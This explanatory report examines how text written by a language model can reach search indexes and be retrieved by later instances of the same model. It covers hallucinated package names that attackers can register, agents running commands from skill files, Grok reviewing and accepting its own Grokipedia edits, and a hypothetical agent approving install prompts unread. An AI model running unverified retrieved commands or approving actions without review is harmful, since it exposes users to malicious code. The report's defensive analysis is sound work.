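# When AI agents retrieve web text written by their own model: how the feedback loop works and how to assess it

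## How a model's text can come back to it through search

A large language model generates text using its weights, which are numbers its developer sets by training the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Many products also connect the model to a search engine, so that its answers can draw on pages newer or more specific than anything in the training data. Because people and programs publish a great deal of model-generated text online, a model that searches the web can find text that the same model wrote earlier for somebody else. The result can be a retrieval feedback loop, in which a model's text goes online, a search engine stores it, and other running copies of the model retrieve it, which influences what those copies write or do next.

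### Instances, agents and search indexes

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation or task. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines it as the software and model at run time together with their "unique state, memory, and interaction history". All instances of a model run on the same weights but ordinarily don't share conversations, so the others can't see what one instance tells a user until a person or program puts it where they can find it.

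An agent is an instance that uses tools, such as web search, a command line or a publishing account, to carry out a task. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes agents from other AI systems because they take actions in the world. A chat instance that picks up a wrong command shows it to the user, while an agent may run it.

A search engine picks its results from an index, which is a stored, searchable copy of web pages. Google says its engine works in three stages. Programs called crawlers download pages, the engine analyses them and may store them in the index, and when a query arrives, the engine looks for matches in the index. Google does not guarantee any of these stages for a given page. It also groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group, so fifty copies of an article do not automatically become fifty search results.

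Retrieval means fetching documents from an index and placing them in the model's context, the text the model processes before and while it answers. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Web search*, the model may or may not search, depending on the prompt, and it often consults more pages than it cites.

### What comes from the weights and what comes from the page

Once a page is in the context, the model has two sources for its answer, and they can disagree. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) represents the outcome as a weighted sum. In simplified notation, each candidate answer gets the score

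λ × (score from the weights alone) + (1 − λ) × (score with the retrieved pages)

and the candidate with the highest total wins. The factor λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the question. It is high for well-known facts, where models rely on what training left in the weights, and low where the model's confidence is low, so that the retrieved text decides.

The value of λ can decide which answer wins. In an invented example, the right answer scores 4 from the weights and 1 from the pages, while a wrong answer that the pages support scores 1 and 5. At λ = 0.8 the right answer wins, 3.4 to 1.8. At λ = 0.2 the wrong one wins, 4.2 to 1.6. The formula is a researcher's abstraction, and no product has an explicit λ setting, but experimental results are consistent with it. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested six models on conflicting evidence in different languages. Accuracy was highest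 where the models already had the right answer in their weights in both languages, and lowest where they had it in neither.

A gap in a model's knowledge of a topic makes it more likely to write something false about it. Other instances of the model have the same gap, so they are more likely to accept the falsehood when they read it. A person who knows little about the topic can at least ask someone whose knowledge has different gaps.

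### The loop in five steps

The steps are write, publish, index, retrieve, and repeat or act. The example for each step is Quillmere, an imaginary Python library for reading tide-gauge records. Its maintainers distribute it through PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, under the name `quillmere-core`.

1. *Write.* A blogger asks an instance for a beginner's tutorial. The training data held little about Quillmere, and the instance tells readers to run `pip install quillmere-tools`. No such package exists. This kind of slip is ordinary: Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five recent models and checked the package names in the output against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions referred to packages that did not exist.

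2. *Publish.* The blogger posts the tutorial on a public platform without trying the command. An agent with a publishing account could do the same with no person involved.

3. *Index.* A crawler finds the page and the search engine stores it, or does not.

4. *Retrieve.* Weeks later a developer asks another instance of the same model how to install Quillmere. The instance searches, and the tutorial enters its context.

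5. *Repeat or act.* The instance passes the wrong command on. If the developer copies the answer into a public help page, a second page now carries the error and the cycle can start again. If the instance is an agent, it may run the command itself.

Steps 3 and 4 are the hardest to observe from outside, and the best recent test of them is an experiment on live products. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a concept that had not appeared on the web and published posts about it on platforms that AI search services already cited often. Eight of the ten services cited the posts within seven days, the quickest after 24 hours. In a related test on topics with little competing material, even forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress site drew no citations within a week. Whether text enters the loop therefore seems to depend heavily on where it appears.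 The researchers drafted the posts with a language model's help, but they did not set out to match each service with text by its own model.

At step 5, the installation fails if the registry has no package called `quillmere-tools`, and a competent agent will then probably look for the right name and drop the wrong one. But anyone can register an unused name, and if an attacker registers this one, the command installs the attacker's code. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and that at least 23 names the models suggested had previously hosted malware that the registries had since removed.

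A real case comes close to the example. On 17 October 2025 a developer added 47 model-generated "skill" files, which are written instructions for agents, to a public code repository. At least two included instructions to run a package called `react-codeshift`, which did not exist. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that 237 repositories contained the command by the time he registered the name in January 2026 as a harmless placeholder. After an initial burst from automated scanners, the package drew one to four downloads a day. Placeholder packages normally drop to zero, so Eriksen attributes these downloads to agents following the instructions, which is a reasonable inference but not a direct observation. The text spread because people forked and copied the repository, and Eriksen calls the spread "viral, but shallow" because no major repository picked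 it up. He does not describe search playing any part, so the case supports the writing, publishing and acting steps of the loop but does not test retrieval through search.

Eriksen could trace the copies to a single commit. This is rarely possible on the open web, where the same error on two pages does not prove that one copied the other. Two instances of the same model can make the same mistake independently, and so can different models. In Churilov's data, all five models, from four companies, invented the same 104 package names.

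### Facts, framings and dispositions

The wrong command is a factual error that somebody can find by checking the registry, and one correct page may be enough to displace it.

An answer's framing is which options it names and in what order. Suppose the blogger's tutorial compares libraries for tide data, puts Quillmere first and leaves out a good rival. It may do this even if every sentence in it is true. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) show how framing can shift when a model reads its own text. They asked GPT-5.2 ten times who the best streamers were on Twitch, a live-video site, with the same web pages in its context each time. One name appeared in all ten answers and another in only two. They then had the model turn one of its answers into an article, replaced one of the pages with it and asked again, repeating this over several rounds. By the fifth round every streamer appeared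 either in all ten answers or in none, a change nobody could have noticed from a single answer. One streamer who had started in half of the answers was now in all of them, and another who had been mentioned often at first had vanished. Different names survived when they ran the whole procedure again, so chance played a large part in the result.

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across tasks. The tutorial might also show an agent approving every installation prompt without looking at it, and present this as normal practice. If an instance reads the page and then approves prompts unread while installing an unrelated package, it has picked up a disposition from the page. Running the tutorial's own command would not count, because that is following one instruction once. A test for dispositions therefore has to give the instance a task that the page never mentions. Retrieved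 text also stays in one instance's context and does not change the model's weights, so the tendency ends with the task unless the instance writes it into a stored memory or publishes something that passes it on.

Liu and colleagues tested whether an invented concept reached live answers, and Druck and Smith measured framings in simulation, but neither experiment examined how models behave. Evidence that the loop spreads facts does not show that it spreads dispositions, since a model can quote a page accurately without changing how it behaves.

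### Whose text, and what share of it

AI-written text is text generated by any language model, whether or not a person published it. Own-model text is AI-written text generated by the same model that is now reading it. Same-family text was generated by an earlier version of the same product, and it is a separate category because the newer version may have different gaps and habits.

In one round of Druck and Smith's simulation, the model's answers cited 38.9% of the articles made from its own answers, 9.4% of the other AI-written pages and 7.4% of the human-written ones. The citation rate for own-model articles was about four times that for other AI-written pages, which was only slightly higher than the rate for human-written ones. The comparison favours the own-model articles because each was made from an answer to the question being tested. A page that the same model wrote for a slightly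 different purpose might be cited less often. Druck and Smith also could not tell whether the model preferred the articles' content or their style.

Own-model text is also harder to count. Detection tools such as GPTZero estimate only whether a model wrote a text, so Druck and Smith, who used GPTZero, could not establish which of the AI-written pages cited by ChatGPT had come from its own model. The definition also misses human text shaped by a model's suggestions. If a writer asks a model for a list of libraries and then writes the article personally, the model's selection and framing still come back through search.

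Pool share is the fraction of all candidate documents for a query that are AI-written, and exposure share is the fraction of retrieved documents that are AI-written. If twelve pages in the index explain how to install Quillmere and models wrote nine of them, the pool share is 9/12, or 75%. If a search returns five of those pages and four are AI-written, the exposure share is 4/5, or 80%. Both shares can also be calculated for the searching model's own text. If that model wrote four of the twelve pages and three of the five results, its text makes up 33% of the pool and 60% of the results.

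The AI-written share of the top search results can be higher or lower than the AI-written share of the pool. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took 1,000 questions, collected ten web pages for each and added up to twenty AI-written articles. With all twenty added, 67% of the pool and about 80% of the top ten results were AI-written, both with BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by matching words, and with a ranker built on a language model. These articles were competent summaries of existing pages, and the accuracy of the final answers stayed close to its starting level of 68%. They then repeated the test with articles that a model had deliberately filled with plausible errors. At the same pool share, the error-filled articles made up 19% of BM25's top results but less than 0.1% of the language-model ranker's. A large pool share is therefore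 a poor guide to harm unless one also knows what kind of text is in the pool and which ranker is used.

Both fractions depend on the query, so a figure for the whole web can mislead about any particular one. Thousands of pages explain how to install a famous library, but there may be only a handful for Quillmere. A topic like this is called a data void, meaning that few or no good pages exist and one new page can dominate the results. Liu and colleagues deliberately created a data void by inventing their concept, so their eight out of ten was measured on an easy target.

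### Serious route or self-limiting noise

The question to assess is whether the loop is a serious route by which many copies of one model fail together, or noise that limits itself. People who write tutorials make different mistakes, so a reader who compares a few pages will often notice them. But instances that share weights and read the same page can all make the same mistake, in which case comparing their answers won't reveal it.

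Evidence for the serious reading would have to cover the whole cycle. Measurements on live systems would have to show that instances often retrieve text written by their own model. Controlled comparisons would have to show that instances that read such text repeat its errors, or change their conduct, more often than instances of the same model that did not read it. The comparison is needed because shared weights alone already produce matching mistakes. Affected instances would then have to publish text where search engines index it, often enough that each one affects more than one other on average (a reproduction number above one, in epidemic terms). This would also have to happen faster than retraining, the slower route by which web text can return to a model, in which a developer changes the weights.

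A break somewhere in the cycle would be evidence for noise. Rankers might keep bad pages out, as the language-model ranker did in Yu and colleagues' work. Errors might fail on first use, like a command for a package that does not exist. Most answers might go to private conversations that crawlers cannot reach. Instances might also read different pages, which would scatter the errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that one query, sent twice to the same service, can return different cited sources. According to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, the loop might even do some good where a question has one right answer and copies converge on it. The same article cautions that Druck and Smith's work is a simulation without peer review, from a firm that advises companies on their visibility in AI search.

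Both readings could also be right, for different queries. The loop might die out immediately for famous libraries but continue for Quillmere, because the model's weights contain little about it and the index has only twelve pages on it. Average rates over all queries would not show this difference, so the evidence has to be broken down by how much other material exists on each topic.

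## Tracing the routes by which model-written text reaches a search index

In the Quillmere example, a blogger posted the tutorial on a public platform, where a crawler found it. Model-written text also gets online when companies publish it on their own sites, when agents post it without asking anyone, and when people repeat in their own words what a chatbot told them. To trace a page back, an investigator needs to know who published it, whether anyone read it before publication, and which model wrote it, because without the model's name, own-model text looks like any other AI-written text.

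A crawler also has to find the page, which it does mainly by following links from pages it already knows and by reading sitemaps, which are lists of addresses that a site's owner provides. Crawlers generally can't read anything behind a login.

### Articles that firms generate in bulk

Much of this text comes from firms that want visitors from search. Some search engine optimisation (SEO) agencies, which help their clients' pages rank well, now use language models to write posts in automated pipelines. In Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source*, the consultant Pedro Dias writes that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, have cut traffic to clients' sites, so agencies publish more pages in the hope that AI search will cite them. He cites a study by Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, which found that "best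 X" lists made up nearly 44% of more than 26,000 pages that ChatGPT had used as sources.

Dias also describes a case from September 2025. Lily Ray, who works in SEO, asked the AI search service Perplexity for the latest news in her field, and the answer described a "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system that Google had not released. Perplexity cited two AI-generated posts on agency blogs. A false claim had passed from a generated page through an index into an answer, with no sign that anyone had checked it. Dias does not identify the model that wrote the posts, and Perplexity offers models from several companies, so the case can't establish that a model retrieved text it had written.

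In one traceable case, an AI-generated page was the source for another. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Grok (June 2026)* (Law, 2026) ranks the sites that xAI's chatbot Grok cites most often. The byline belongs to Ryan Law, a marketing director at Ahrefs, but according to a note below the table, an AI agent called Agent A generates the article and updates it every month. SEO Day's *Top 50 most-cited websites in Grok 2026* (2026) retells the ranking and adds advice for marketers, such as posting more on Reddit. It is labeled "Created with the support of AI and editorially reviewed", and its listed author is Kurt Ivanovich, an "AI system". It also keeps a sentence about Agent A's monthly updates that describes the Ahrefs page. Both publishers disclose that they used AI, but neither names the underlying model, so a reader can't tell whether the same model wrote both pages.

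### Answer pages and encyclopedias that companies publish

Some sites publish model-written answers themselves. In September 2023, a Google search for "can you melt eggs" showed a box at the top of the results stating that an egg can be melted. According to We Got This Covered's *Can You Melt Eggs?*, the text came from Quora, a question-and-answer site that had begun to place AI-generated responses above those of its users. The programmer Tyler Glaiel, who publicised the result, suspected that Quora ranks highly because it has a page for almost any obscure question.

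Google's featured snippets show a short passage from a website that its search system has found. In the egg case, the snippet system only had to select the Quora passage and display it. The case is therefore good evidence that a generated error can get from a site to the top of a search page, but it does not involve a model rereading its own text.

Chatbot companies also host public pages of conversations that users choose to share. A search engine can index these pages if its crawler finds a link to them and the company hasn't told search engines not to index them. In the summer of 2025, shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's results, and OpenAI removed the option to make them discoverable. Hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations appeared there that August. Nobody checks these pages for accuracy, but their origin is clear because their web addresses include the chatbot's name.

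Grokipedia is a far larger body of company-published text. Musk launched this online encyclopedia on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, and *What did Elon change?* (2025) counted 885,279 entries at launch. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), Grok generates and revises the articles and assembles their citations. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk said Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia page and "remove the falsehoods, correct the half truths and add the missing context".

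Many Grokipedia entries are only partly Grok's work. Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that articles were often almost entirely copied from Wikipedia, and that quality fell where the two differed. For example, the entry on the Canadian singer Feist added a line saying that her father died in 2021, but cited a 2017 article. Articles adapted from Wikipedia carry a Creative Commons licence, while *What did Elon change?* notes that the rest fall under the same terms as the Grok chatbot's output. The licence notice is therefore a rough way to separate Grok's text from copied human text, which few other sites offer.

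Grok also checks the articles. EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, reports that they carry the caption "fact-checked by Grok" and the age of the check. The caption names the product but not the version, and xAI has released several versions since the launch, so own-model and same-family text remain hard to tell apart.

Readers can suggest edits, and Grok decides on them. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in CJR, found that by February 2026 Grok had submitted more than three-quarters of the suggestions. It accepted about two-thirds of its own and 70% of those from people. Review does filter out some suggestions, but Grok has the same gaps in knowledge when it reviews as when it writes. On 31 January, for instance, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the Jeffrey Epstein files had never mentioned him, although the batch released the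 day before mentioned him several times.

Errors can also stay up because nobody is maintaining the site. Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (2026) reported in August that the articles had not changed for months. Updates resumed only in September, but the pages stayed online in the meantime, so other systems could still retrieve them. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) found two entries about himself in November, one of which merged his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name.

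### Which chatbots cite Grokipedia

Other companies' chatbots began citing Grokipedia within weeks of its launch. According to The News' *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk's Grokipedia*, Glen Allsopp of Ahrefs tested ChatGPT with 13.6 million prompts and found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 responses (1.9%) and English Wikipedia in nearly 2.9 million (21%). Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI search products cited Grokipedia less often.

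The same article gives a much lower figure from the marketing company Profound, 0.01% to 0.02% of daily ChatGPT citations for Grokipedia. The two figures measure different things, since one response can contain many citations. That would explain a gap of about a hundredfold only if responses contained about a hundred citations each, so the two firms' prompts probably differed as well. Analysts said the citations appeared mostly in answers to niche or highly specific questions, which have few competing pages.

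The visibility of these pages in search changed quickly. In November 2025 the LSE Impact Blog (2025) found that Grokipedia articles barely appeared on the first page of Google's results. By mid-February 2026, after the rise in chatbot citations, Dias reported that the site had lost most of its visibility on Google. Law, in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, adds that Grokipedia did relatively well in ChatGPT and poorly in AI Overviews, which depend heavily on Google's ordinary rankings, so a page that is almost invisible in one search product may still be easy to retrieve in another.

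In all these cases, one company's model read text from another company's model. Grok citing Grokipedia would be the clearest same-company loop, but the counts above cover only other chatbots. The best available evidence is Law's ranking of the fifty sites that Grok cited most across 1.9 million US queries in June 2026, and Grokipedia is not among them. The fiftieth site received about 0.3% of the top fifty's citations, and Grokipedia would fall far below that if Grok cited it as rarely as Profound found that ChatGPT did. The ranking therefore doesn't show that Grok cites Grokipedia, but it is too coarse to rule it out. According to the LSE Impact Blog, Grok seemed unlikely to send readers there, but this was an impression from the site's first weeks.

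Grok appears to reread its own text inside Grokipedia, because an instance presumably needs an article in its context to propose a change to it, even when an earlier instance wrote that article. This loop doesn't depend on a search engine, and it ran at scale on a public site until the freeze in April.

Grok's public replies on X are another possible source. x.com is twelfth in Law's ranking, with 142,842 different pages cited, but the ranking doesn't separate Grok's replies from posts by people. In 2025, xAI said that Grok had searched for its own surname and picked up a viral meme about something it had called itself, which suggests that Grok's past output can come back to it.

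### Text that agents publish on their own

An agent publishes on its own when no person approves the individual text, even though someone set up the account and gave the agent its instructions, as Ahrefs did with Agent A. The skill files in Eriksen's case fall just outside this route because a developer added them to the repository.

Grokipedia offers the clearest view of volume, although the published figures need care. Law divided 737,930 pages by the days since launch to get almost 6,000 new pages a day. That total is smaller than the 885,279 entries that *What did Elon change?* found at launch, so it can't be a full count and probably reflects how quickly Ahrefs' crawler found the pages. EDMO reports more than six million articles by mid-January 2026. From the launch figure, that is growth of about 64,000 articles a day over about eighty days, roughly ten times Law's rate. Many of those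 articles were adapted from Wikipedia, so Grok wrote fewer than that from scratch each day.

The slower figure also matters for a search index, because search can't return text that no crawler has found. Links help crawlers find pages, and Law found that Grokipedia pages had an average of 83 links each to other Grokipedia pages, but only about two links per page from outside Grokipedia.

Coding agents can post in many more places. With the right permissions, they can open an issue (a public bug report or request), comment on someone else's, or edit a project's documentation. Public code-hosting sites link these pages to the project, so a crawler can find them. Sites have different rules on AI-written posts. Some tools add a line naming themselves to the changes they make, but an agent that posts through its owner's account may leave no sign that an AI wrote the text.

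Model-written comments are much harder to count than Grokipedia's articles. The public record shows which account posted a comment and when, but not whether a person wrote it, pasted it from a chatbot or left an agent to post it unattended. Only the platform or the agent's operator could determine this from their logs, so a count based on labelled accounts will be too low.

### Articles that repeat a chatbot's claim

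A chatbot's claim can also reach a search index through a page that a person wrote. On 21 March 2023 the writer Juan Buis asked Google's new chatbot, Bard, how long it would be before Google shut it down. Bard answered that Google had already shut it down that day. Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023) reported the answer and traced it to a joke on the discussion site Hacker News, where somebody had predicted that Bard would last a year.

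The Windows Central article accurately reported Bard's false claim about the shutdown. By the next morning, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was stating the shutdown as fact and citing articles about Bard's mistake, including that one. The reporter complained in Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat* that the two chatbots had made the site look like a source of fake news. The error had passed from one company's model to another's in about a day, through reporting by a journalist who knew it was false.

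The evidence supports only a passage of text from Google's model to OpenAI's, because Windows Central names the joke as Bard's source and the news articles as Bing's. Some details do hint at a loop within OpenAI's models. Bing's chatbot used the same OpenAI technology as ChatGPT, according to Fierce Network's *Oops! Google's new AI tool Bard showcases artificial stupidity*. The Verge's *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) reports that somebody had used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the shutdown. If Bard had relied on that coverage, OpenAI's text would have returned to an OpenAI model through Google's chatbot. Bing's answer had changed to the correct one before The Verge's reporter finished writing.

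The egg answer took a similar path. After Ars Technica reported on it, a user who repeated the search found that Google's box still showed "yes", now citing the article about the mistake. This account rests on one person's post, but it fits the Bard case. A report that quotes a false claim to correct it also gives search systems another page containing the claim.

Most people who take material from a chatbot don't quote it. Axios describes a study by Wharton's Gideon Nave, Christian Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke. Individuals who used ChatGPT as a research partner produced stronger ideas, but groups of users tended to converge on similar ones. Bloggers who get their library picks from one model may therefore recommend the same few, and an editor who checks each article's facts won't notice because each article is accurate on its own.

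### Listing the routes open to one agent

The operator of an agent has information that outsiders lack, including its permissions and logs, and can list its routes in five steps.

1. List every place where the agent is able to write. Go by the permissions on its accounts and keys, because its instructions may mention only some of them.
2. Open one example of each kind of output in a browser without logging in. If it opens, check whether the site asks search engines not to index it.
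3. Use the logs to see how often a person changed or rejected a draft before it went online. An approval step in which nobody has ever rejected anything is weak evidence of checking.
4. Write down what the page discloses: the account, any AI label, and the model and its version.
5. Search for a distinctive sentence from each output with the same search tool that the agent uses. Google's results can't stand in for this, as Grokipedia's uneven visibility showed. The search may also turn up copies on other sites.

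Suppose Quillmere's maintainers run an agent that answers issues in their public repository, drafts documentation and replies to users' emails. In step 1 they discover that its key also allows it to publish new releases on PyPI, which nobody had intended. The list might then look like this:

| Output | Check before publication | Model named? | Can a crawler reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to issues | None | No, only the agent's account name | Yes, through links in the repository |
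| Documentation | A maintainer reads each draft and often changes it | No | Yes, through the site's sitemap |
| Emails to users | None | No | Not unless a user posts one publicly |
| PyPI package descriptions | None | No | Yes, through the package's public page |

Removing the release permission closes the PyPI route immediately. The issue replies are more pressing, because they are posted without anyone reading them first and Quillmere is a data void. The maintainers could have a person approve any reply that contains an installation command, and add the model's name and version to every reply. The emails are harder to trace, because if a user copies one into a forum post, the maintainers will find it only if the user kept the wording.

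## Checking the rules that sites and search engines set for AI-written text

Quillmere's maintainers control their own repository, but much AI-written text goes onto sites run by others. Many of those sites have rules about it, as do the search engines that crawl them. How far a rule can interrupt the loop depends largely on where it is applied. When a moderator deletes a generated post, every search engine that later revisits the page loses it, and only copies on other sites survive. When Google leaves the post out of its index or ranks it very low, other search services may still retrieve it, as ChatGPT did with Grokipedia.

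### Stack Overflow's ban and the dispute over proof

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned generated answers in early December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. According to *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow* (2022), people were flooding the site with ChatGPT's responses, which moderators said "have a high rate of being incorrect". The version of the ban in force in July 2026, Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), bans all use of generative AI in posts, including having a chatbot reword an answer the user wrote.

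Crediting the chatbot does not make a generated answer acceptable on Stack Overflow. The site argues on its help page that even credited text "may not honestly or fairly represent the sources of knowledge used".

Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose default rule is milder. According to *Proposed changes to Help Center articles to include mention of AI-generated content* (2024), users have had to reference any text that came from an AI tool since February 2024. At least fifteen sites, including Mathematics, Super User and Ask Ubuntu, chose the stricter "not allowed" version instead, so whether a referenced AI-generated answer is acceptable depends on the site.

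Volunteer moderators enforce these rules, and in 2023 they went on strike over how this was done. In their open letter, *Moderation Strike*, they objected to a new company policy "establishing that AI-generated content is de facto allowed on the network". The dispute is hard to settle because a moderator often has only the text to go on. If the company demands strong proof, most generated posts stay up, but if it accepts weak proof, some people lose answers they wrote themselves, or lose their accounts. In January 2024 Stack Exchange added a banner to Stack Overflow that draws attention to the policy. The banner may deter some people from posting generated text, but it doesn't help identify it.

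*Unraveling the Impact* tried to measure the effect of Stack Overflow's ban by comparing the change there with the change over the same period on Reddit, which had no new rule (a difference-in-differences design). A simple before-and-after comparison could not have separated the ban's effect from ChatGPT's, because the two arrived almost together. The study found that Stack Overflow's users wrote their answers differently after the ban. This result depends on the assumption that ChatGPT would otherwise have affected both sites in much the same way, which is doubtful if programmers adopted it sooner than most people. The study also examined votes and the language of posts, but neither shows how many generated answers stayed online.

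### English Wikipedia's move from deletion to a ban

English Wikipedia's volunteer editors started with the worst pages. In August 2025 they adopted a speedy-deletion criterion, G15, which lets an administrator delete a page without the usual week of discussion. According to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, it applies when a page could only plausibly have come from a language model and one can assume that nobody gave it a reasonable review. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists the accepted signs, including leftover chatbot phrases such as "Up to my last training update", citations of papers that do not exist, and citations unrelated to the subject, such as beetle research in a computer science article.

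G15 catches careless use of generated text, but someone who deletes the leftover phrase and checks that each reference exists can get past it, even if the references don't support the text. In January 2026 Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students write Wikipedia articles for their courses, warned that generated text often wasn't supported by the sources it cited.

Two broader rules followed. The first became a guideline on 24 November 2025 and told editors not to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison 2025). Many editors regarded it as a placeholder, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The current rule, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, dates from 20 March 2026 (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). It bars editors from using a model to generate or rewrite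 article text. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other Wikipedias under separate guidance.

Detection combines software with human judgement. Since December 2025 an automatic filter has checked edits for signs of generated text, and since September 2026 another has looked for references that seem to come from a chatbot. Since 24 September the editing page has also warned users who paste text that still contains a chatbot's metadata. Editors need more than stylistic evidence to sanction anyone because, as the guideline notes, some people naturally write like a language model.

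Once editors have established that an account has a history of AI use, Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets them revert a series of the account's contributions without reviewing each one. They can do this if the timing and pattern of the contributions match edits that were very likely generated. If the account is the only significant contributor to an article, they can propose the whole article for deletion. If nobody objects within five days, an administrator checks that the requirements hold and deletes it. Anyone can restore the text, but they must first check it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

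This shifts the work of checking to whoever wants the text back, and that work is considerable. Wiki Education ran the detector Pangram over 3,078 articles produced in its programmes since 2022, and it flagged 178 of them, about 6%. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, about half of the organisation's staff then spent a month reviewing those articles.

Five days is a short wait by Wikipedia's standards, but Liu and colleagues found that AI search can cite a new post about a day after it appears. A model could therefore retrieve and repeat a generated article before Wikipedia deletes it, if the site lets search engines index it during the wait.

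The published evidence shows more about how much enforcement takes place than about whether it works. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported in October 2025 that the number of edits by accounts blocked for using language models was doubling about every 100 days. More people may have been adding generated text, editors may have become quicker to block them, or both. Deletion counts would be ambiguous in the same way. Testing whether the rules work would require sampling live articles before and after each rule change and estimating how many were AI-generated.

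Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources also tells editors not to cite AI-generated text, so an editor should not use a Grokipedia article, for instance, to support a claim. If editors follow the rule, it keeps errors on other sites' AI-generated pages out of Wikipedia articles.

### Google's test of purpose and value

Google does not ban text just because AI wrote it. In February 2023, Sullivan and Nelson (2023) wrote for Google's search quality team that appropriate use of AI was within the guidelines, and that publishers had long used automation. Using AI mainly to manipulate rankings violated the spam policies.

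Google introduced its rule against "scaled content abuse" in March 2024. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines this as generating many pages for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users. The earlier policy covered automatically generated text, but the new one applies "no matter how it's created", so a company that pays people to write thousands of worthless pages breaks it too. Google therefore no longer has to show that a machine wrote a page before acting against it.

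The definition was unchanged in late 2026. Google's examples include using generative AI "to generate many pages without adding value for users" and scraping other sites and stitching their text together. Google uses automated systems to look for breaches, and human reviewers can impose what it calls a manual action. The site may then rank lower or disappear from the results.

Secondhand accounts of the policy can mislead. Practical Ecommerce's *Google Spam Policies, Explained* lists "Using generative AI to create content" as an example of a violation, but omits the policy's conditions about the number of pages and their lack of value. It also reports that in March 2024 Google issued widespread manual penalties to sites with excessive AI-generated and low-grade content.

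On 15 May 2026 Google added a statement to its spam policies that they also apply to generative AI responses in Search. PPC Land (2026), a news site about search advertising, notes that this introduced no new rules. The policies now mention attempts to manipulate AI responses as well as rankings, which covers the lists that SEO agencies generate for AI Overviews.

Google has published one figure for the effect. In an April 2024 update to *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), it said users would see 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in search results, rather than the 40% it had expected. The figure is Google's own. It covers poor pages of every kind, so it does not give the reduction in AI-written text, and it combines the effects of the spam policies with those of changes to Google's ranking systems.

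Traffic to a single site is also hard to interpret. Grokipedia lost visibility on Google in early 2026, but that alone isn't enough to tell whether Google applied its scaled content policy to the site's many Grok-generated pages, because Google changes its ranking for many reasons. A manual action would be better evidence, since Google notifies the site's owner.

### Bing and MSN

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, used to be stricter than Google. Its old guidelines described text generated without "any active intervention of a human" as malicious and promised penalties. In February, Southern (2026) reported in Search Engine Journal's *Bing Adds GEO To Official Guidelines, Expands AI Abuse Definitions* that Microsoft had rewritten them. Under the new guidelines, Bing may exclude from its index "large-scale content generated without oversight, quality control, or editorial review".

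That puts Bing's rule at the indexing step. Search Engine Land had earlier described how Bing already weighed a page's quality before indexing it. A page left out of the index should also stay out of Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, wherever Copilot depends on that index.

The rewritten guidelines also let publishers take their own pages out of the loop. A page with the NOARCHIVE tag can appear in Bing's ordinary results, but Copilot can't use its content in answers. With NOCACHE, Copilot can use only the address, title and snippet. Quillmere's maintainers could put NOARCHIVE on documentation that nobody has checked yet, and people could still find it through Bing. Search Engine Journal notes that Google has not published a comparable explanation of how these tags affect its AI answers.

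MSN, Microsoft's news site, has a stricter rule than Bing. The *MSN AI content policy* bans unreviewed AI-generated text, with very limited exceptions, and publishers must guarantee by contract not to supply any. Microsoft may demote or remove suspect articles and can suspend the publisher. Text that a person has reviewed, approved or edited counts as "AI-assisted" and is allowed. Microsoft recommends disclosing the AI assistance but doesn't yet require it. The suggested wording is that AI helped to create the article, without the model's name.

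The tutorial with the wrong installation command would fare very differently under these rules, depending on where the blogger put it.

| Where the tutorial appears | Does it break the rule? | Step at which the rule acts | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, as an answer | Yes, even if a chatbot only reworded it | Publication | Moderators remove it |
| English Wikipedia, as an article | Yes | Publication, usually once the page is live | Speedy deletion if the signs are obvious, otherwise a slower process |
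| A blog in Google's index | No, it is one page written to help a reader | Indexing and ranking | None under the spam policy |
| A blog in Bing's index | Probably not, because it is not large-scale | Indexing | Exclusion, if the whole blog is generated in bulk |
| MSN, through a publishing partner | Only if nobody reviewed it | Publication | Demotion or removal, and possible suspension of the partner |

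The page stays in both search engines because their rules are about bulk content, and in a data void one page is enough. A well-regarded host can also help it. Google says in its site reputation policy that it generally presumes a new page to be as good as the rest of its domain, and it doesn't count ordinary forum posts as site reputation abuse.

### Accounts that agents operate

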